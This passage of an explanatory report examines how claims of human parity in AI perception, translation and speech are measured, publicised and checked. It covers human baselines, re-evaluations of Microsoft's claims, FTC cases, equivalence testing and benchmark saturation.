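There is no human figure to compare with the 86% for consistency, because nobody asked people to answer the variants or repeat a question. If people erred at random 9% of the time, they would answer 16 in a row correctly only about 21% of the time. A careful person might do much better, but the result gives no reason to think that models are less consistent than people on these questions as a whole.

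Vision may be an exception. On the full pool of 315 original questions, people were most accurate on vision, at 84%, and least accurate on mathematical and symbolic tasks, at 76%. On the original questions that survived, the 18 models averaged 83% on vision and 98% on mathematical and symbolic tasks. This reverses the order for people, although the percentages aren't directly comparable because the two sets of questions differ. People's overall score is lower partly because they make clerical slips, such as leaving one out when listing the capital letters in a sentence.

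### How people saw the pictures

A human score on a visual test also depends on how long people could look and whether they knew what to look for. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 101 papers that introduce benchmarks of questions about images. Only 49 report a human baseline, and 28 of those do not give the number of participants. One paper mentions a time limit and one gives the screen resolution. Readers therefore cannot tell under what conditions people earned their scores, though the original studies may have been careful.

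To measure how much such details matter, the researchers took 96 questions from each of ten benchmarks and reduced each question to two possible answers. A hundred people took part online and 20 in a laboratory. They saw each picture either for 80 milliseconds, usually too short to move the eyes, or for as long as they liked. The question appeared either before the picture or only afterwards. The table gives the results for the online group:

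| Condition | Time to look | Question before the picture | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glimpse | 80 ms | No | 66.9% |
| Cued glimpse | 80 ms | Yes | 68.7% |
| Free viewing | Unlimited | No | 75.8% |
| Guided search | Unlimited | Yes | 81.0% |

Thirteen of the 20 models in the study beat people who had only glimpsed the picture, but just six beat people in the guided search. On one benchmark, RealWorldQA, the human score varied by 24 points between conditions. Having more answers to choose from also lowered accuracy, by 16 to 21 points depending on the condition, when another 33 people answered 192 of the questions with all their original options.

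The guided search is the fairest comparison, since a model also receives the question with the picture. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 93.5%, 12.5 points more than people. But the pictures were between 2.5 and 6.7 inches wide on the screen, and people could not zoom in. This was a severe handicap on V\*, which tests perception of tiny details in large photographs. People scored 60.6% on it, where guessing would give 50%. In the paper that introduced V\*, people scored 98.95%.

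Two of the other benchmarks, Winoground and MMVP, also have published human scores. The published Winoground score of 89.5% is close to the 87.5% that Kang and colleagues measured, but the published MMVP score is 95.7%, compared with their 82.5%. Replacing the measured scores with the published ones on all three benchmarks would raise the human average from 81.0% to about 86.4%, still seven points behind Gemini. This correction is rough, because the published scores cover more questions and use other answer formats. Zooming in would probably also help people on RealWorldQA and on MME-RealWorld, which has many high-resolution pictures, so the true gap may be smaller.

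People and models also tend to miss different questions. Eleven of the stronger models often correctly answered questions that most people in the guided search had missed, and 76% of those questions came from V\*, RealWorldQA and MME-RealWorld, where small details matter. The models' mistakes were spread more evenly over the ten benchmarks. The error consistency between people and the models most like them was about 0.4, while one person's agreement with the majority of the others averaged 0.63 on the same scale.

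## How companies announce parity, and who checks

In October 2020 Xuedong Huang, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's AI services, said the company had achieved "five major human parities" in five years: in speech recognition, translation, conversational question answering, reading comprehension and image captioning. Headlines about such claims usually leave out the limits of the test, which the papers usually state. Microsoft had shared its translation data, so outside researchers could re-examine that claim. They found that professional translators preferred the human versions. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, has acted against two AI companies over accuracy claims that it said they could not support.

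### From the paper to the headline

The captioning claim became broader between the research paper and the product announcement. Hu and colleagues claimed only that their model had a higher CIDEr score than people. Their paper's final title doesn't mention people, but an earlier one began with "Surpassing Human Performance", and Microsoft's *Novel object captioning surpasses human performance on benchmarks* still quotes it. The company's notice to customers, *Azure Cognitive Services has achieved human parity in image captioning* (2020), attributes parity to the commercial service and names the benchmark only below the headline.

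For telephone speech, Xiong and colleagues described their human error rate of 5.9% as an indication of how a trained professional performs on industry-standard work. Engadget's *Microsoft's speech recognition engine listens as well as a human* (2016) reported that people miss 5.9% of what they hear on average, generalizing one vendor's result on one set of calls to human hearing as a whole.

In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018), Hassan, Aue and colleagues wrote that they did not claim their result would carry over to other languages or kinds of text. The headline of Microsoft's post on its translation product's blog, *Neural Machine Translation reaches historic milestone* (2018), omits the word "news" that appears in the paper's title.

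Alibaba's researchers, Yan and colleagues, said their system did worse than people on questions about numbers because it had trouble counting objects and people found it easier to read text in pictures. Alizila, Alibaba's news site, and the text published in Mid-East.Info's *Machine Achieves Better Results than Humans in Understanding Visuals* mentioned none of this. The Mid-East.Info text and Computer Weekly's *Alibaba tops global AI challenge* do include a caution about jobs from Si Luo, who led the company's language research. He said the result did not imply that robots would replace people.

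The table adds two claims about synthetic speech, from Microsoft in 2024 and the American start-up Sesame in 2025.

| Claim | Researchers' wording | Headline or announcement | Benchmark | Source of the human figure | Product named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, telephone speech, 2016 | "has reached human parity", with separate error rates for Switchboard and CallHome | "as well as a person does" | NIST 2000 calls | Microsoft's transcription vendor | Cortana, Xbox |
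| Microsoft, translation, 2018 | No significant difference from professional translations of one test set | "with the same quality and accuracy as a person" | WMT 2017 news | A vendor hired by Microsoft | Microsoft Translator, which did not yet use the new methods |
| Microsoft, captions, 2020 | "surpassed the human CIDEr score" | Azure "has achieved human parity" | nocaps | The benchmark's crowd workers | Azure, Seeing AI, Word, Outlook, PowerPoint |
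| Alibaba, visual questions, 2021 | "similar or even slightly better results" | "outperformed humans in understanding images" | VQA | The benchmark's leaderboard | Alime Shop Assistant |
| Microsoft, synthetic speech (VALL-E 2), 2024 | Parity on two datasets | "Human Parity" in the paper's title | LibriSpeech, VCTK | The original recordings | None |
| Sesame, synthetic speech, 2025 | Level with people on isolated clips, behind them in conversation | "Crossing the uncanny valley of conversational voice" | Expresso | The original recordings | A voice companion |

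Some announcements kept the researchers' qualifications. When Microsoft's ImageNet system passed the human error rate in 2015, the company mentioned only a "milestone" in its headline and repeated the researchers' warning against a broader claim. Its 2016 speech recognition announcement has a section headed "Parity, not perfection", but mentions background noise and accents only near the end.

### The Chinese–English translation claim

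A translation has no single correct wording, so Hassan and colleagues defined parity by human ratings. Under their definition, a machine reaches parity if its translations of a test set do not score significantly differently from human translations. The researchers hired a vendor to translate about 2,000 news sentences from scratch. Bilingual crowd workers then saw a Chinese sentence with one translation and rated from 0 to 100 how accurately it conveyed the meaning.

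Raters gave Microsoft's system, which combined nine models, an average score of 69.0 and the vendor's translators 68.5. They gave the human translations that came with the test set only 62.1, so the gap between the two sets of human translations was far larger than the half-point gap between the machine and the vendor. Microsoft deserves credit for choosing the vendor's translations as the harder comparison. Its public translation service scored 56.0.

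Under this definition, a smaller study is more likely to report parity, because it can miss a real difference that a larger one would find. This happened in Microsoft's own tests. The researchers ran the rating three times on the same sentences, comparing their system's translations with ones people had made by correcting Google Translate's output. Two of the three runs showed no significant difference, but when the researchers pooled all three, Microsoft's system was significantly better.

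Two academic teams re-examined the claim in 2018, using the translations that Microsoft had shared. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020) combined and extended the two teams' work. In the main experiment, which used only articles originally written in Chinese, professionals chose between the machine's version and the vendor's without knowing which was which. Translators judged whether the meaning was right, and native English revisers, who did not see the Chinese, judged how well the English read.

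| Judgement | Preferred the machine | No preference | Preferred the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning, single sentences | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% |
| Meaning, whole articles | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% |
| Fluency, single sentences | 31.7% | 17.3% | 51.0% |
| Fluency, whole articles | 22.0% | 28.5% | 49.5% |

The professionals had no significant preference when judging the meaning of single sentences, which agrees with Microsoft's result, but they preferred the human translation once they saw whole articles. One reason is that a machine translating sentence by sentence can be inconsistent. In an article about a Hong Kong festival, the machine translation used "2016 Ullambana Cultural Festival" in one sentence and "2016 Python Cultural Festival" in the next. A rater who sees only the second sentence may not realise anything is wrong.

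The revisers preferred the human English even in single sentences. Microsoft had missed this because it asked its raters only about meaning.

Läubli and colleagues also compared two professional translators with three language-technology researchers whose native language was Chinese. Both groups ranked the human translation first, but only the professionals' preference was statistically significant. With so few raters, the gap between the groups may be due to individual differences as much as to training.

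The test set gave the machine an advantage because half of its Chinese sentences were translations from English, and translated text tends to be simpler and less varied. Raters significantly preferred the human version of sentences originally written in Chinese. They rated the machine slightly higher on the sentences translated from English, but that difference was not significant.

The evidence is weaker on meaning than on fluency. When raters compared whole articles for meaning, 104 judgements favoured the human translation and 74 the machine's, excluding ties. If the judgements were independent, a split like this would arise by chance about 3% of the time, but two raters judged each article, so they were not fully independent. The researchers also ordered a second professional translation, which an editor had revised heavily for fluency. Raters did not significantly prefer its meaning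 to the machine's, even in whole articles. In 2018 the machine was therefore level with some professional work in accuracy, but clearly behind both human versions in fluency.

A larger test supported the re-evaluation. At the translation conference WMT in 2018, an English–Czech system beat the human reference translation. The next year, the organisers used only original source texts and showed raters the surrounding document, and the human translation scored significantly higher than the same system. Using stricter tests, *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) rejected most of the claims from the 2019 conference but upheld parity for English–German.

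### Synthetic speech: VALL-E 2

In June 2024 another Microsoft team put the claim in its paper's title, *VALL-E 2: Neural Codec Language Models are Human Parity Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers*. VALL-E 2 needs only a few seconds of recorded speech to read a text aloud in the speaker's voice. The researchers tested it on audiobook clips from LibriSpeech and on VCTK, a collection of sentences read by about 110 English speakers with various accents.

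Listeners judged two things. They compared the synthetic version of a sentence with the original recording for naturalness, and they rated how closely each voice resembled the speaker in the short sample. The researchers also ran a speech recogniser on both versions and measured its word error rate (WER), to check that the words came out clearly. They defined parity as beating the real recordings on all three measures:

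- WER(real) − WER(synthetic) > 0
- naturalness(synthetic) − naturalness(real) > 0
- similarity(synthetic) − similarity(real) > 0

To claim parity, the 2018 translation system only had to avoid scoring significantly below humans, whereas VALL-E 2 had to score above them. But VALL-E 2's definition of parity sets no minimum lead, so a tiny advantage that arose by luck would count.

The similarity measure may also favour the machine. People sound slightly different from one recording to the next, while a system that imitates a sample can copy its tone and even the sound of the room. A synthetic voice can therefore resemble the sample more closely than another recording of the same speaker does.

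All the recordings were short passages people read aloud, so the listeners did not judge whether the voice could hold a conversation. The researchers said their conclusion rested only on these two datasets. They described VALL-E 2 as purely a research project, with no plans to put it into a product, and warned that people could misuse it to impersonate others.

Sesame tested conversational speech the following year. Listeners who compared isolated clips had no clear preference between its synthetic voice and recordings of people. When they heard the preceding part of the conversation and chose the more fitting continuation, they consistently preferred the human recordings. Adding context revealed the machine's weakness, as it had in translation. Sesame published this result in its launch post, but the headline gave no indication of it.

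### What companies gain

Every announcement in the table up to 2021 names a product. For captioning, Huang sped up adding the new model to Azure so that Microsoft could announce the research result and offer the service at the same time. Researchers gain publications and citations, and a laboratory known for being first probably recruits more easily, though this is harder to document.

Companies value being first even when the lead is tiny. Fortune (2018) reported that Alibaba had scored 82.44 on a Stanford reading test on which people scored 82.304. Microsoft scored 82.650, but its result became final a day later, and Alibaba claimed to be first. In its 2021 publicity, Alibaba also mentioned a reading test from 2019 on which its model beat people by 0.54 to 0.539. If the model's score was rounded to two decimal places, the real figure could have been as low as 0.535, below the human score.

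*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) argues that readers should be sceptical of claims about human-like ability because the people who make them often profit from them. One of its examples is Meta's Llama 4. Yann LeCun, formerly the company's chief AI scientist, said that the team had used different models for different benchmarks and that the results were "fudged a little bit". Another is FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that OpenAI had funded and then used to advertise a new model. The funding stayed secret until the model's launch. The two cases show that companies have the motive and the opportunity to make a score look better than it is, but neither involved a comparison with people, and Branford and Kraft concede that widespread misconduct is hard to prove.

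Money can also bias results without any dishonesty, because careful tests are expensive. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) makes this argument with a simple economic model. Let V be the value to society of a valid benchmark, C the cost of making it valid and α the share of the value that the company paying for it receives. Society does best by maximising V − C, but the company maximises αV − C. Suppose a better human baseline costs $50,000 and is worth $200,000 in total to the people who rely on the score. A company that receives a tenth of that value gets only $20,000, so it won't pay for the baseline.

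A company about to claim parity has even less incentive to measure human performance carefully, since a better baseline might undermine the claim. A rival can benefit from that better baseline. IBM paid for a more careful measurement of human transcription when Microsoft's claim threatened IBM's standing in speech recognition. Both companies had a commercial motive, which is a reason to judge them by their methods.

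### Rivals, shared data and hidden tests

The record also supports a more favourable view of the companies. Microsoft submitted its human transcripts of the telephone calls to the Linguistic Data Consortium for publication, and outside researchers later analysed them. In 2017 Microsoft adopted IBM's stricter figure for human performance. The strongest evidence against the translation claim came from translations Microsoft had shared. The papers on captioning and visual question answering report the scores on which people did better.

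Corrections are slower than announcements, and fewer people see them. In October 2020, Huang still listed translation among five tasks on which he said Microsoft had reached human parity, two years after the first re-evaluations and seven months after the combined paper.

Hidden test sets, such as the private speech recordings on the Open ASR Leaderboard and NIST's face photographs, limit training on the answers but don't improve a weak human baseline. That requires measuring people again, which Zhou, Chen and colleagues did for Visual7W, a multiple-choice benchmark, in *On the Human-level Performance of Visual Question Answering*. They could not fully reproduce the human result. Their participants did significantly worse on "where", "when" and "how" questions, and the researchers traced the problem to wrong options that were not clearly wrong. Esposito and Zhang recommend keeping live test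 questions secret but publishing the procedures for making and scoring them, which would let outsiders find such faults in the method.

### The Federal Trade Commission's cases

In December 2024 the FTC announced a case against IntelliVision, whose face recognition software runs in home security systems. The company had advertised that its software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market, had no gender or racial bias, and was trained on millions of faces. According to the FTC's complaint, IntelliVision had trained the software on images of about 100,000 people and then generated variants of those images. The complaint also cited NIST's tests, in which the software was not among the 100 best algorithms and its error rates varied with sex and region of birth. The FTC also said the company lacked adequate evidence for its claim that a photograph or video could not fool the system.

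The order, which became final in January 2025, forbids IntelliVision from misrepresenting its software's accuracy, its performance across groups, or its ability to resist fake faces. The company must have competent and reliable tests to support any such claim.

Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. In April 2025 the FTC said that independent testing had found an accuracy of 53% on general text, barely better than chance if half the texts were human. Workado had told customers that the tool's training material included blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC said that the underlying model had been trained to classify only academic writing, so the advertising concealed a distribution shift. The FTC's order, final in August 2025, bars Workado from making claims about its detectors without reliable evidence and requires the company to keep that evidence,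 notify customers and report on its compliance.

Both companies settled without paying a fine, so no court ruled on the allegations. Neither case involved a comparison with people. A claim like Microsoft's about telephone speech would be harder to challenge, because the company had measured the error rates it reported. The FTC would probably have to show that customers took the headline to mean something more, such as that they would get the same accuracy on their own recordings.

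## What a sound comparison with people requires

A sound test of parity compares a machine with people whose skill suits the claim, on the same items and under comparable conditions. Researchers must also decide in advance what difference is too small to matter, and collect enough data to rule out a larger one. Microsoft and Alibaba set no such margin in their parity announcements. Where people wrote the reference labels, researchers can sometimes use a mathematical method from 2021 to prove that a machine beats the average person, but the proof fails if the machine has learned people's mistakes.

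### Choices that changed the verdict

Before testing anyone, researchers choose the people, the time and context they get, the items, the labels and the metric. Each of these choices changed the result in at least one case:

| Choice | Case | One way | Another way |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | ImageNet, 2014 | GoogLeNet did worse than an annotator who had practised on 500 images | It did better than one who had practised on 100 |
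| Time | Questions about pictures, 2026 | 13 of 20 models beat people who only glimpsed the picture | 6 beat people who read the question first and had unlimited time |
| Context | Chinese–English translation | Professionals had no clear preference on the meaning of single sentences | They preferred the human version of whole articles |
| Items | Microsoft's captions | The machine led on familiar objects | People led on novel ones |
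| Labels | Emphysema on chest X-rays | CheXNet had an AUC of 0.926 by the software's labels | Its successor had 0.704 by specialists' labels, against 0.911 for radiologists |
| Metric | CallHome | Microsoft's machine made slightly fewer errors in total | The professionals wrote far fewer wrong words |

The fair comparison depends on the claim. Transcribers working at their ordinary pace are the right comparison for software meant to replace their service, but not for a claim that a machine hears as well as people can.

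For claims about general ability, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), recommends testing a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. It also recommends reporting the percentage of people a system outperforms instead of comparing the system with one average. The percentage is more informative, but it still depends on who is in the sample. For example, the face recognition algorithm that equalled the median student in 2018 would rank near the bottom among forensic examiners.

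Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, also object that many human baselines come from people who were easy to recruit. They propose a scale based on the world's population, and use a language model to estimate from existing test results how everyone would do. They excluded questions that need a picture, so the scale does not yet cover visual perception.

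It is hard to test people and machines under the same conditions. For *RAIL* (2026), a benchmark for models that process sound, 24 listeners heard each clip only once and scored 64.0% on the auditory processing questions. A model also receives the clip once, but it can use the whole recording while working out an answer, whereas a listener has to rely on memory. Forgetting may therefore have lowered the human score. IBM, by contrast, let its transcribers replay the telephone calls.

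Psychologists distinguish performance, the score someone gets, from competence, the underlying ability. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* credits Firestone with applying this distinction to comparisons between people and machines, and notes that awkward test formats can hide a model's abilities too. In one experiment from *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) made the conditions of an object recognition test more equal, and a difference that earlier researchers had reported disappeared.

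For questions about images, Kang and colleagues recommend showing people the question first and letting them look at the picture for as long as they like. People and models should also get the same answer options and scoring. If small details matter, researchers should let people zoom in, or state that display size limited the human score.

### Why "no significant difference" is not parity

A standard significance test checks whether the data would be surprising if there were no difference. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* that a non-significant result can occur either because any difference is too small to matter or because the study had too little data to detect one that does.

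Researchers often overlook the second possibility. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and almost all based the claim on a non-significant result. Microsoft made the same mistake when it defined parity in translation, as did the Stanford group when it counted ten findings with no significant difference as "radiologist level".

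Suppose a person and a machine each answer 500 questions, not the same ones, and both score 90%. The 95% interval on the difference between them is

0 ± 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 500 + 0.9 × 0.1 / 500) = ±3.7 points

The machine could therefore actually be more than three points worse or better than the person. Narrowing the interval to ±2 points takes about 1,730 questions each.

An equivalence test requires evidence that the difference between the machine and people is small. Researchers first fix a margin, say two points. They test two hypotheses: that the machine is worse by at least two points, and that it is better by at least two points. They may claim equivalence only if they can reject both, each at the 5% level. This gives the same answer as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin.

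In the example with 500 questions, the 90% interval is ±3.1 points, so the test can't establish equivalence within two points even though the scores are identical. By Lakens's formula, the person and the machine would each have to answer about 3,850 questions for the study to have an 80% chance of establishing equivalence within that margin, if they are in fact equally good. Fewer are needed if both answer the same questions and tend to miss the same ones, because a paired test is then more precise.

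A difference can be statistically significant and still fall within the equivalence margin. On the 1,500 ImageNet images that both GoogLeNet and the first annotator classified, the annotator was 1.7 points ahead, with a 90% interval from 0.5 to 2.9 points. The data show equivalence with a margin of three points, although the annotator was probably slightly better, but not with a margin of two. Someone who sets the margin after seeing the scores can therefore choose it to get the conclusion they want.

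Tomek and colleagues advise setting the margin at the smallest difference that would change a decision, which depends on the task. The best face recognition systems miss 0.20% of true matches between mugshots, so with a two-point margin, a system that missed eleven times as many would count as equivalent. A ratio works better when errors are rare. When drug regulators compare a copy of a medicine with the original, they require the 90% confidence interval for the ratio between the two to lie between 0.80 and 1.25.

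A hospital may accept software that is better than its radiologists by any amount, as long as it is not much worse. Medical researchers check this with a non-inferiority test, as the Swedish mammography trial did. *Reporting of Noninferiority Margins on ClinicalTrials.gov* describes the non-inferiority margin as the loss of effectiveness that is acceptable in return for benefits such as lower costs or better safety. Researchers must set the margin while planning the trial and justify it from earlier studies or clinical needs.

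These calculations allow for chance in the choice of items, but the choice of people also matters. IBM's three transcribers averaged 5.3% errors on Switchboard after their transcripts were checked, and its machine made 5.5%. Based on how much the three differed, a rough 90% interval runs from the machine being 0.2 points better than a typical transcriber of this kind to 0.6 points worse. That supports parity within a margin of one point, but not half a point. On CallHome the interval is 2.0 to 3.8 points worse, which is outside both margins. Three people are a very small sample, and the calculation does not account for chance in the choice of calls.

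### Proving a machine better than the people who wrote the labels

An equivalence test treats the reference labels as correct. If people wrote those labels, the score measures agreement with people, so it cannot directly show that a machine is more accurate than people.

Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, found a way around this for tasks with a fixed list of possible answers. They assume that each item has one true but unknown answer. Several annotators label every item independently, and a majority vote combines their labels. The method then calculates an upper limit on the average annotator's accuracy and a lower limit on the machine's. If the machine's lower limit is above the annotator's upper limit, the machine is superhuman, meaning more accurate than the average annotator.

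The limit on human accuracy comes from how often annotators agree. Two annotators always agree when both are right. Xu and colleagues assume that if one annotator is right about an item, the other is at least as likely to be right as usual. This is plausible because easy items are easy for most people. The chance that both are right is then at least the product of their accuracies, and they agree at least that often. Averaging over all pairs gives

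average human accuracy ≤ √(average agreement)

The limit on machine accuracy comes from how often the machine matches the majority vote. Where the majority is right, a match is a correct answer. Where the majority is wrong, a match is a mistake. Xu and colleagues assume that on those items the machine gives the true answer more often than it repeats the majority's error. The credit it wrongly gets for repeating errors is then smaller than the credit it wrongly loses for being right, so

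machine accuracy ≥ share of items on which the machine matches the majority

For example, suppose five annotators label each photograph and any two of them agree on 81% of the photographs. Their average accuracy is then at most about 90%, the square root of 0.81. The strict proof also includes each annotator's perfect agreement with themselves, which raises the limit to 92.1% for five people and matters less as the group grows. If a machine matches the majority vote on 94% of the photographs, its accuracy is at least 94%, which is above both limits, so it is more accurate than the average annotator.

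These percentages come from a sample, so the method also calculates how confident the conclusion can be. Let H be the limit on human accuracy, M the limit on machine accuracy and N the number of items. The researchers choose two allowances for bad luck, h and m, that together use up the gap between the limits:

M − m = √(H² + h)

confidence = 1 − exp(−2Nh²) − exp(−2Nm²)

In the example, the best choice of allowances gives about 91% confidence with the strict limit and 10,000 photographs. With only 1,000, the formula gives no confidence, because its allowance for chance is very cautious.

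Xu and colleagues tested the method on computer-generated pictures with known answers. Ten crowd workers picked the most common colour in each of 100 pictures containing 20 to 40 coloured objects. Another 100 pictures tested shapes in the same way. The workers were right 84% of the time on colours and 54% on shapes. Both assumptions held, and the method certified the stronger of two neural networks once it had more than four annotators for colours and more than six for shapes.

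The researchers also applied the method to language tests, where nobody knows the true answers. On 10,000 pairs of sentences, a model matched the combined human labels 91.9% of the time, against a human limit of about 88%, and the confidence that the model outperformed people was over 99.9%. On a test of whether film reviews are positive, the gap was also more than three points, but with only 1,821 sentences, the confidence was at most 62%.

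The proof can fail when the machine shares people's errors. Imagine a large group of annotators labelling 1,000 photographs, 200 of them misleading. On each misleading photograph, 60% of people give the same wrong label and 40% give the right one. Everyone labels the other 800 correctly, so the average person is 88% accurate. Two people agree on 52% of the misleading photographs (0.6² + 0.4²) and on 90.4% of the whole set, so the method puts human accuracy at no more than 95.1%. Using this method, we would conclude that a machine that always gives the majority's label is 100% accurate and superhuman. But it would be wrong about all the misleading photographs, so its real accuracy would be 80%, eight points below the average person's.

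Mistakes that people share with one another but not with the machine do less harm, because they increase agreement, which raises the limit on human accuracy and makes it harder to certify a machine. The greater danger is that a machine trained on labels by the same kind of people, as most machines in perception are, can learn their mistakes. ImageNet networks had learned which of several valid labels the labellers tended to choose, so they may have learned some of their errors as well. The experiment with coloured shapes could not reveal this problem, because its networks had trained on computer-drawn pictures with known contents.

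Xu and colleagues recommend checking the assumptions on a small set of true answers. Perception researchers can often get these. For example, a biopsy confirms a cancer, official records identify a face, and a script gives the words someone read aloud. The method is also impractical for ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, because it works best with more annotators than possible answers. It also compares a machine only with the average annotator, who may be an untrained crowd worker.

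### Do the objections to language tests apply to perception?

Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) argued in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* that claims of superhuman language understanding had no adequate basis. They examined the reading test SQuAD and SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tasks. The best systems beat people on six of the ten. Their objections concern the people used for comparison, the questions, the labels and the scoring. Some of these objections apply more strongly than others to perception tasks.

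People and systems often answered different sets of questions. On most SuperGLUE tasks, people answered 100 questions while systems answered the full test, which in one case was so large that the 100 made up 3% of it. A random sample is unbiased, but at 90% accuracy a score on 100 questions has a margin of error of about six points either way. The problem is milder for ImageNet's 5.1% human error rate, for which the annotator labelled 1,500 of the 100,000 test images. In the Switchboard and forensic face experiments, people and machines got the same material.

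Pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour, and for some tasks the researchers did not report it. On one task with unreported pay, people got 18.2% of yes-or-no judgements wrong. Declerck and colleagues suggest that poor pay may have lowered human scores, though they did not test this. Low effort could also plausibly explain why professional transcribers left words out of their transcripts of telephone calls. It is much less likely to explain the errors of forensic examiners, who had three months to do their task.

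Some labels were wrong. According to one passage, shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, yet the benchmark's answer to "is it bad to wash your hair with shower gel" is "true". A system may learn patterns in the training data that lead it to such answers, while a careful reader is marked wrong. ImageNet and the chest X-ray collection also had many wrong labels. But wrong labels do not always favour machines. The accuracy of Google's ViT-3B on ImageNet rose after a panel reviewed its apparent mistakes.

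Systems can also be right for the wrong reasons. Some language models did surprisingly well at judging whether one sentence follows from another without seeing the first sentence. The same problem arises in perception, where the pneumonia network could exploit differences between hospitals and some newer models answer questions about X-rays without using the image. Testing a system on data from another source, or withholding the image, can expose such shortcuts.

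Automatic scoring and human disagreement are serious problems for captions and open questions, where several wordings may be equally good. They matter less in face recognition, because two photographs either show the same person or they don't. Detecting pneumonia from an X-ray is an intermediate case, because the patient either has pneumonia or doesn't, but the X-ray may not show which.

Declerck and colleagues also want a system to explain its answers before anyone calls it superhuman. This is their least convincing requirement for perception, since people recognise a friend's face without being able to say how. Requiring explanations is reasonable when they are part of the job, as in a forensic report, but then the benchmark should test people's explanations as well.

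They acknowledge that weak evidence for superhuman performance does not show that people are better, and say that settling the question would take properly designed tests. Perception researchers have since run several such tests. Machines still outperformed people on ImageNet in 2022, after the people had trained for months and the labels had been reviewed, and did very well against forensic examiners on masked faces. The objections therefore undermine many of the early claims about perception, but not all of the later ones.

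### Standards for human baselines

In 2022, Cowley, Natter and colleagues wrote in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* that machine learning researchers had no standard framework for measuring human performance, and they proposed one. Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed human baselines in 2025. According to Romero and colleagues, whose team includes Wei, the review found small or convenience samples, different test items for people and models, and no reporting of uncertainty.

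McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, drew on that review for a reporting standard. It covers tests of whether AI models could help someone misuse chemistry or biology, but its rules for human baselines would suit perception equally well. At a minimum, a report must give:

- the number of participants and their qualifications
- their scores
- the time they were allowed and the resources they could use

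For full credit, a report must also state the recruitment method, the uncertainty of the scores, the participants' incentives and the time they actually spent on a typical question. It must disclose any important differences between the human and machine tests, such as a shortened version for people. A developer that has no human baseline must explain why and offer another point of comparison. McCaslin and colleagues also repeat Wei's advice to calculate beforehand how many participants a study needs.

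The standard covers how well a study reports its human test, not how good the test was. ImageNet's human baseline would do well on several points because the researchers published the annotators' training, pace, interface and scores, even though one person is too small a sample.

*Humanity's First Exam* is an example of a well-documented human baseline. The researchers did not let anyone answer a question they had written or reviewed, and they recorded how long people took, a median of 1.5 minutes per question. An independent reviewer then separated people's mistakes from faults in the questions, which a human score alone does not distinguish.

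Practice lags behind these proposals. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three AI developers' reports from that spring with STREAM and found noticeable gaps. In a wider review, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts assessed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. Only 32.4% of the papers compared models with a human baseline, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. About half of the visual benchmarks that Kang and colleagues audited had a human baseline. Although some benchmarks don't need a human baseline, almost any comparison of scores needs a measure of uncertainty.

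Bean and colleagues were mainly concerned with construct validity, or how well a benchmark score reflects the ability that researchers claim to measure. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence for it, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. They recommend, among other things, separately measuring any other skill that could affect the score. Kumar and colleagues had done something like this for Labeled Faces in the Wild when they tested people on photographs with the faces hidden. People still did so well that even a fair comparison on the whole photographs would have measured more than face recognition.

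## How benchmark saturation is measured and how fast it comes

In 2026 Akhtar and colleagues examined 60 language benchmarks and found that 29 could barely separate the five best models. Their sample contains no tests of vision or speech. The broadest study that covers vision uses results up to 2021, and about a third of the progress curves it could trace had flattened early. A curve can flatten because machines have mastered the task, but also because of wrong labels, a short test or a lack of interest.

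### The saturation index

The index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the uncertainty that comes from having a limited number of test items. Let s₁ and s₅ be the two scores, as fractions, and n the number of items:

n_eff = √n

SE = √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / n_eff )

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 when the two scores are equal and approaches 0 as the gap grows relative to the uncertainty. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when the index reaches 0.7 and very high when it reaches 0.9.

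One of the paper's examples is MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems on which the best model scored 99.2% and the fifth-best 98.2%. Here n_eff is √500, or 22.4, and SE is √((0.992 × 0.008 + 0.982 × 0.018) / 22.4), or 0.0338. The gap of 0.010 gives R = 0.296 and an index of 0.92. A simpler check supports this result. The best model solved five more problems than the fifth-best, and even if it solved every problem the other did, a 5–0 split would arise by chance about 6% of the time.

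The square root in the first line is unusual, since a standard error normally uses n itself. Akhtar and colleagues chose it because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise look unsaturated almost automatically. On MATH-500, the square root makes the uncertainty nearly five times as large. With all 500 items counted, the index would be 0.14, which they would call low saturation. Across the 60 benchmarks, switching to the full n hardly changes the ranking (the correlation is 0.92), but only 18% stay in the same category. The ranking is therefore much more reliable than the count of 29.

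The index measures only the gap between the top scores, so it also cannot distinguish saturation from stagnation, where those scores bunch together well below the ceiling. LiveBench, a regularly updated language test, has an index of 0.99 although the best models score only about 79%. In their conference slides, Akhtar and colleagues use the first version of ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles, as the example of stagnation that later ended.

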